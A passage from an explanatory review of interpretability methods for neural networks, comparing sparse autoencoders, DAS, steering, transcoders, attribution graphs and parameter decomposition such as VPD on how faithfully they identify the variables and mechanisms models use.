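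The criticism is stronger for the facts in GPT-2 XL. Each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it could succeed without representing anything more general. Makelov and colleagues also suggest that the effect is strongest when a direction is fitted to little data. Testing directions on new examples would therefore help, although the MLP direction in GPT-2 Small still had its misleading effect on sentence templates and names that were not in the training data.

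In Wu and colleagues' own experiments, swaps succeeded 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP layer, close to the original results. Although the two groups use different terms, both conclude that the model uses little or no information from the MLP layer about the position of the names.

### Changing one attribute without the others

Intervening on an inaccurate direction often has side effects, so a stricter test also checks that other facts stay the same. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark by Huang, Wu and colleagues, does this for facts about entities such as cities. If a component encodes a city's country, replacing its value for Paris with its value for Tokyo should make the model place Paris in Japan, but the model should still say that people in Paris speak French. Huang and colleagues compared five families of methods on the language model Llama2-7B, and a version of DAS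 trained with several objectives at once performed best.

Mueller and colleagues included part of this test in MIB, along with tasks that involve other variables. In multiple-choice questions, they looked for the position of the correct answer separately from its letter. In addition problems, they looked for the carried 1. They compared neurons, principal components and SAE latents by training a mask to select the best set of each to swap. For comparison, they trained directions with DAS and swapped the whole activation vector.

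The table shows the percentage of swaps that gave the predicted output, averaged over layers. The city results are also averaged over country, continent and language. The first three columns are for Gemma-2-2B and the last is for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Components | City attributes | Answer position, questions about colours | Answer position, science questions | Carried 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained with DAS | 65 | 77 | 76 | 54 |
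| Neurons | 58 | 63 | 63 | 47 |
| Principal components | 53 | 52 | 64 | 37 |
| SAE latents | 55 | 51 | 54 | 38 |
| Whole activation vector | 47 | 44 | 43 | 35 |

DAS did best, as expected, because it was the only method that learned its directions from the variable being tested. More importantly, SAE latents did worse than neurons in every column. If SAEs had isolated these variables, choosing the right latents should have been easier than choosing among neurons that each respond to several things.

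The comparison has limits. A mask can select many neurons at once, so a good score doesn't show that any single neuron is a variable. The SAEs came from public collections and weren't trained for these tasks. Mueller and colleagues point out that the questions about colours were also an unfavourable test of PCA, because there were only about 100 training examples. Still, the results are strong evidence that these SAEs are not a convenient way to find variables that a researcher already has in mind.

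Swapping the whole vector gets about half of the city tests right because of its side effects: half of the tests require the answer to change, and half require it to stay the same. In the multiple-choice tasks, averaging over layers hides some successes. At the best layer, even swapping the whole vector moved the answer position correctly in 77% of tests on the colour questions, compared with 65% for SAE latents.

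As in the board-game tests, a low score can also mean that the researcher is looking for the wrong variable. Every method scored near chance on the carried 1 in Gemma, and even the best results in Llama were weak. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not carry a 1, or may represent it in a way that no set of directions captures.

The newest results come from a November 2025 competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team added nonlinear functions to DAS and raised the average score for city attributes in Llama-3.1-8B from 65% to 75%. The score for the carried 1 didn't improve. The team's more flexible method did about as well as its simpler one, so most of the gain didn't depend on the extra flexibility.

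Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't contain. The method could compute the variable itself from information in the activations, then change the activations to produce the right output. A higher swap score is therefore not always better evidence about the network. The competition received no new results for SAEs.

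### Dictionaries built with knowledge of the task

SAEs have done better when researchers trained them on the task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, also used the sentences about Mary and John to study GPT-2 Small. They described each sentence by three attributes that earlier research had found to matter: the indirect object, the repeated name, and which of the two names came first.

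They then built a supervised dictionary with one direction for each value of each attribute. The direction for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation on sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences. To change John to Mary, they subtract John's direction and add Mary's. An edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next word as it does when they insert the activation from a real sentence with the new name.

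An SAE edit could remove one latent and add another, with the pair chosen in one of two ways. The first method used the latents whose activity best matched the attribute, as a researcher relying on labels would. The second used an algorithm to find the latents that brought the activation closest to the desired one, regardless of what they seemed to mean.

SAEs with an L1 penalty were clearly worse than the supervised dictionary, but TopK SAEs were competitive with it, especially when the algorithm chose the latents. Keeping the decoder directions at their random starting values made the edits much worse. Korznikov and colleagues found the same in their causal editing tests on Gemma-2-2B.

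An SAE could also pass with a latent for each combination of the two names and their order. Swapping one latent for another would then make any edit perfectly, but it would replace everything at once. Such latents wouldn't separate the attributes, just as a "blue square" latent doesn't separate colour from shape. The researchers therefore also measured how much of the original reconstruction each edit removed. An edit that succeeds while removing little is good evidence that the latents separate the attributes.

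However, the researchers trained the successful SAEs only on sentences of this kind and allowed three active latents per activation, which matches the number of attributes. SAEs trained on general text did even worse at editing. Replacing activations with their reconstructions also damaged the model's performance on the task, while reconstructions from SAEs trained on the task preserved it well. The results show that an SAE can find usable variables in a narrow setting, but not that one trained on general text will contain them.

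### Steering language models

Steering is practical for testing many concepts because it needs only a direction, whereas swapping requires a second input with a known difference. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, tests steering on 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The model has to include the concept in its answer while still following an instruction and writing fluently. Another language model rates each of these three from 0 to 2, and a low rating on any of them makes the overall score low.

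Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, averaging about 0.9. Directions learned from labelled examples did better than SAE latents, which averaged less than 0.2. Mueller and colleagues consider this consistent with their own SAE results.

Steering worse than a prompt is only weak evidence that a latent is not a variable, since a prompt can use the model's whole computation. The comparison with labelled directions is more relevant because steering with them also changes the activations along a single direction. But that comparison may have used the wrong latents, because *AxBench* chose them by descriptions of the text that activates them, and a latent that detects a concept need not make the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), found that choosing latents by their effect on the output made steering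 two to three times better, which brought SAEs close to supervised methods. This is encouraging for controlling models, but it also means that a label based on inputs is an unreliable guide to what a latent does.

Interventions have given more favourable results for NMF. In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2025), Shafran, Geiger and Geva factorised the MLP activations of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 into components, each a small group of neurons that are active together. These components steered the models better than SAE latents did, and better than a strong supervised method that uses the difference between average activations with and without a concept.

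This suggests that steering groups of neurons in the network's own layers can control its behaviour better than steering directions an SAE learns from the residual stream. It is weaker evidence that the network uses each group as a unit, because steering along the dormant neuron in the toy network would also change the output. A component fitted to real activations can't be entirely dormant, but the part that varies across inputs could still differ from the part that affects the output. Swapping a component's value between inputs, with and without the part that the output weights map to zero, would help to rule this out.

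### Predicting the effect of an edit

The most convincing positive results for SAEs come from edits whose effects researchers predicted from what the latents seemed to represent. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025), Marks and colleagues estimated how much each latent in a language model affects a particular output and the latents in later layers. They kept the latents and connections with the largest effects. The resulting circuits explained the model's behaviour with far fewer latents than the number of neurons needed to do the same.

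Marks and colleagues also used the latents to correct a biased classifier that distinguished professors from nurses using a language model's activations on short biographies. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could succeed by detecting gender instead of profession. The researchers inspected the latents that affected the classifier and ablated those they judged to concern gender. On biographies where gender and profession were unrelated, the classifier then identified professions much more accurately and depended much less on gender. Ablating neurons worked less well, even when the researchers used balanced data to choose them.

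This is a better test than steering with a single latent. The researchers chose what to remove by interpreting the latents, and the edit had the predicted effect on data where the misleading correlation was absent. Removing arbitrary directions would be unlikely to eliminate gender information while preserving information about profession. But the result concerns the latents as a group. As with the soft-frozen SAEs, a group can work well even if none of its latents is a variable the model uses on its own.

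## Do methods that look at weights and later layers do better?

An intervention can reveal that a component points slightly the wrong way, but doesn't correct it. Several newer methods therefore choose components based partly on how the network uses the layer, much as the regression between brain areas V1 and V2 did. They get this information from the network's output, gradients, the computation between layers, or the weights.

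### Preserving the network's output

An end-to-end SAE has the same encoder and decoder as an ordinary SAE but a different objective. Training inserts the reconstruction ĥ into the network in place of the activations h, runs the remaining layers, and minimises

KL(p(h) ‖ p(ĥ)) + λ(|α₁| + … + |αₘ|)

Here p(h) and p(ĥ) are the network's output probabilities before and after the replacement. The KL divergence measures how much they differ, and is zero only if they are identical. Reconstructing directions that don't affect the output no longer reduces the loss, so training no longer favours using latents for them. The useless high-variance direction described earlier is an extreme example. Braun and colleagues found that end-to-end SAEs needed significantly fewer active latents, and fewer latents in total, to preserve the same performance.

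But an objective that preserves the output can give a latent the right values without fully determining its direction. In the example with a and b, suppose a latent has the value a + b. Its decoder direction could be (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) or (3, −2), because the next layer adds the two entries and gets a + b each time. A reconstruction could even produce the right output through a pathway that real activations never use, like the dormant neuron in the toy network.

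The objective also still favours combinations, because the dictionary with a "blue square" latent preserves the output as well as the one with separate latents and is sparser.

### PCA on activations and gradients

The Local Interaction Basis (LIB; Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) adds a second stage to PCA. It starts at the network's last layer and works backwards, applying four steps at each earlier layer.

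1. Apply PCA, drop directions with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to a variance of 1.
2. For every input, compute the Jacobian, a table of how much each component in the next layer changes when the activations move along each direction.
3. Stack these tables and find the perpendicular directions that account for most of the changes.
4. Drop directions with almost no effect on the next layer, and scale the others by the size of their effect.

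This solves the example with a and b. Since a has a variance of 4, the first step replaces it with a/2. The next layer computes 2(a/2) + b, so its gradient is (2, 1) on every input. Only one direction affects the layer's output, and the value along that direction is proportional to a + b.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested LIB on five small transformers trained on modular addition. In the middle layer, they counted about 14 PCA components across the five networks that seemed irrelevant to the output, but only 3 LIB components. In small image classifiers, LIB found one direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread this distinction over several components. When they set the value along this direction to the average for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This is good evidence that the network uses the direction to tell animals from vehicles,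 although the category explained only 54% of the variance along it.

LIB did not help much with language models. In GPT-2 Small, its components were no easier to interpret than PCA's. With either method, researchers could remove 80% to 95% of the connections between components in neighbouring layers before the loss rose by 0.1. LIB's advantage was small and noisy. One possible reason is that LIB, like PCA, can't separate features in superposition.

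### Transcoders, crosscoders and attribution graphs

A transcoder imitates a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. For an MLP layer that turns x into y, it computes α = ReLU(Wx + b) and minimises

‖y − (α₁φ₁ + … + αₘφₘ)‖²

while allowing only a few latents to be active. Each latent therefore has one direction that it reads from the layer's input and another that it writes to the layer's output.

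A crosscoder uses one set of latents to reconstruct the activations of several layers together, so a feature that persists across layers can have one latent instead of one per layer. A cross-layer transcoder combines the two ideas. Its latents read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The predicted output of layer L is

ŷ_L = D₁,ₗα₁ + D₂,ₗα₂ + … + Dₗ,ₗαₗ

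where αⱼ holds the values of the latents that read from layer j, Dⱼ,ₗ holds the directions they write to layer L, and the subscript ₗ stands for L.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders to build attribution graphs, which trace how a language model arrives at its output on a single prompt. Most nodes are active latents, and the arrows show how strongly each affects later ones. Barez and colleagues explain that the method replaces the MLP layers with the transcoder, keeps the attention patterns from the original run, and adds a correction for the remaining error in each layer. With attention fixed, a latent's contribution to a later latent's input is its value multiplied by the overlap between the direction it writes and the direction the later latent reads. For example, a latent with a value of 2 and an overlap of 0.5 contributes 1.

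The corrections guarantee that the corrected model matches the original exactly on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the latents are right. When researchers replaced the activations completely with the transcoder's reconstructions, the model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts from a large text collection. The graph also doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another, because it treats the attention patterns as fixed.

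It's unclear how much a transcoder benefits from writing across layers. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compared the two kinds of transcoder in an image network and found that they performed very similarly. Both worked well when they replaced only late layers and got worse when they replaced every layer.

### Structure that passes through a layer

People who argue against studying activations alone accept that ordinary transcoders and crosscoders have some of the same problems as SAEs. Suppose a layer rotates every point in a plane by the same angle, and all the recorded inputs lie on a curve in that plane. A transcoder can predict the output with few active latents by giving each short segment of the curve its own latent, which reads the segment before the rotation and writes it afterwards, even though the layer treats all the segments alike.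 A crosscoder can do the same, because the curve is in both layers. Looking at more layers therefore doesn't help if the same irrelevant structure is in all of them.

Transcoders can also still learn combinations of variables instead of the separate variables. Suppose a layer copies blue, red, square and circle to four separate outputs. A transcoder latent that is active only when blue and square are both present can write both outputs. Four such latents, one for each pairing of colour and shape, reproduce the layer exactly with one active per input, compared with two if each colour and shape has its own latent.

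The x² layer is difficult for a different reason. Its output is made of straight segments whose slope changes where neurons switch on, so a transcoder needs latents that switch on at the same places. The simplest exact solution is to copy the ten neurons, which would be faithful to how the layer works but wouldn't give a single component for x².

### Transcoder latents that copy neurons

Such copies are common in real transcoders. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They called a latent a neuron feature if its read and write directions both closely matched those of the same MLP neuron. In the later layers, roughly half of all latent activations came from neuron features, and in Gemma 3 the share rose from 58% in the smallest model to 83% in the largest.

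These copies also accounted for most of the similarity between the transcoders' computation and the MLPs'. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The similarity was the same with the neuron features alone, but only about 0.05 with all the other latents together. The other latents may therefore predict the layer's output on the recorded inputs without matching how it responds to small changes in those inputs.

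Neuron features were also more reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In transcoders with about 32,000 latents, 78% of the latents that recurred in both runs were neuron features. The share fell to 48% with a million latents, so wider transcoders find some other stable structure. But even the widest had only 22,000 stable latents, about as many as there are neurons, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

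Shabalin and Piotrowski's results weaken the case for transcoders as an improvement on neurons. They kept only a layer's most active neurons and trained a linear map to correct the output. This preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although it reconstructed the layer's output less well. In a test on addition, removing the contributions of neuron features that matched known arithmetic neurons reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

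Transcoders did better than neurons on very specific concepts. Among 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder latent chosen for a phrase was most active on that phrase 76% of the time, while neurons almost never were. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents such phrases as units. They tested only small input changes and mostly single-layer transcoders. In two cross-layer transcoders, the latents that wrote most to later layers resembled neurons least. They take this as a preliminary sign that the connections across layers are unfaithful, but a latent that correctly summarised several layers might not resemble any one neuron either.

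### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights instead of its activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all the weights as one long vector θ and looks for components P₁ to P_C, each as long as θ, with three properties.

- **Faithfulness** means that the components add up to the original weights, which APD encourages by minimising ‖θ − (P₁ + … + P_C)‖².
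- **Minimality** means that each input needs few components. APD estimates from gradients how much each component contributes to the output, keeps the k largest contributors, and trains their sum to give the same output as the full network.
- **Simplicity** means that each component does as little as possible. APD penalises components that read and write many directions or span many layers.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three small networks with known mechanisms. One stored more features than it had dimensions, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread its functions over several layers. In each case, APD found one component per feature or function, with small errors. These networks are a more relevant test than synthetic activations because they compute something.

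However, APD worked only within a narrow range of settings, and k had to be about right. It also needed a lot of memory and compute, because every component is as large as the network. Splitting a network with 28 million weights into 10,000 components would mean storing 280 billion numbers.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by splitting each weight matrix W into subcomponents of the form uvᵀ. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes v as the direction that a subcomponent reads and u as the direction that it writes. A small trained network estimates each subcomponent's importance g on every input, from 0 to 1. Training then replaces W with

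m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each m is a random number between that subcomponent's g and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays as it is. If g is 0, training may remove any part of it, and the output should stay the same. A penalty keeps the g values low. This removes the need to choose k, and Bushnaq and colleagues report that the method recovered the mechanisms in all of APD's test networks and in two harder ones.

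The random removals address the problem with combinations. In the layer that copies blue, red, square and circle to separate outputs, a decomposition with one subcomponent per feature needs two of them for a blue square. The other two output nothing for this input, so it doesn't matter whether training removes them. A "blue square" subcomponent could produce the right output alone, which is sparser. But the "red square" subcomponent also responds to the square, so if training leaves it in place, it adds half a unit of red and half a unit too much of square to the output. The combined decomposition therefore fails when supposedly unneeded subcomponents remain. Transcoders have no equivalent test, because their inactive latents contribute nothing by definition.

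### A language model with 67 million parameters

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed the weight matrices throughout a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside its token embeddings. This is the largest language model for which such a decomposition is clearly reported. By the count in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, it is between ten and a thousand times smaller than the Gemma 2 models that have public SAEs. The decomposition method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), uses random removals and also searches for the most damaging ones.

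VPD found about 10,000 subcomponents that the model used, and each token needed 205 of them on average. Keeping only the subcomponents with non-zero importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after 12% of its training. So the subcomponents capture much of what the model does, but they still miss a lot.

Unlike transcoders for MLP layers, VPD also applies to attention. Bushnaq and colleagues found one subcomponent that helps several attention heads attend to recent words. Removing it greatly reduced attention to those words, while removing any other subcomponent of the same kind had little effect. A method that treats each head as a unit would have split this mechanism between heads.

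Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model using a subcomponent that was active at the start of text emoticons. They changed the direction it writes so that the model would continue with the letter "o". The edit worked, but it also affected other predictions. A small weight change trained on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. They say they deliberately chose an easy case. The edit's success is modest evidence that one can predict an edit's effect from what a subcomponent reads and writes.

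### VPD compared with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders on the same model. When they replaced all four MLP layers, VPD raised the loss less than the transcoders did at the same sparsity, under all three ways of counting active parts. But they had trained VPD to preserve the model's output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer. When they trained both to preserve the output, the best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.2, compared with roughly 0.4 for VPD.

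However, those transcoders' results depended heavily on how they were tested. Some had been trained on the original model's activations at every layer. When they instead received activations containing errors from earlier replaced layers, the increase in loss rose to about 3, while VPD's stayed between 0.32 and 0.42. The transcoders had apparently learned to produce the right output under one set of conditions rather than to imitate each layer. This is a serious concern for any method trained only to preserve the output, possibly including end-to-end SAEs.

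VPD also avoided splitting features into ever narrower ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, and 57% of the latents in a smaller transcoder had several counterparts in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of VPD's subcomponents.

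However, VPD was less reproducible than ordinary transcoders. The table gives the average similarity between each component and its closest match in a run with different starting weights.

| Components | Similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| Transcoder trained to reproduce each layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder trained to reproduce each layer | 0.61 |
| Transcoder trained to preserve the output | 0.44 |
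| Cross-layer transcoder trained to preserve the output | 0.35 |
| VPD, directions written | 0.48 |
| VPD, directions read | 0.52 |

Both kinds of transcoder became much less reproducible when their objective included the output. This fits the example with a and b, where several decoder directions gave the same output. Information about later layers can rule out directions that the network doesn't use while leaving more freedom to choose among the rest. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network must have only one correct set of mechanisms, and they value faithfulness more than agreement between runs.

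### Remaining problems with weight-based methods

VPD's components are only partly faithful by its own standard. If the supposedly unneeded subcomponents were unneeded, removing any combination of them should not matter. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a harmful combination, and 40 after 320 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an intensive search can exploit slight interference between overlapping mechanisms, even though this interference almost never matters. But they have no satisfactory rule for how much robustness is enough.

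The results also depend on how a method defines a simple component. VPD's penalty grows with the number of inputs that need a subcomponent, which favours splitting subcomponents that do several jobs. Suppose the next layer reads a + b, and half of 1,000 inputs contain only a while the other half contain only b. A single subcomponent for a + b has an average penalty of log₂(1,001), or about 10, per input. With separate subcomponents for a and b, each needed on 500 inputs, the average falls to about 9, so the penalty favours two subcomponents. If every input contained both a and b, it would favour one. The weights are the same in both cases, so whether VPD favours one subcomponent or two depends on the data and the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a principled measure of simplicity.

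Methods that decompose weights also make a more basic assumption, that mechanisms add up in the weights. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a 2025 report that questions this. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a related method that reconstructs gradients instead of weights, so researchers haven't settled on what to decompose.

The computation VPD requires is a more practical obstacle. VPD has to balance five terms in its objective and train a second transformer to estimate which subcomponents matter. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation by recovering only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs. That may be enough to study one behaviour, but not to list everything a model can do.

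Direct comparisons so far mostly cover sparsity, reconstruction, readability and agreement between runs. None described here tests parameter decomposition against SAEs or transcoders on the variables in MIB, such as the position of the correct answer. The small networks with known mechanisms would allow a clearer test, because researchers could run every method on the same network and check which ones recover the functions it computes.
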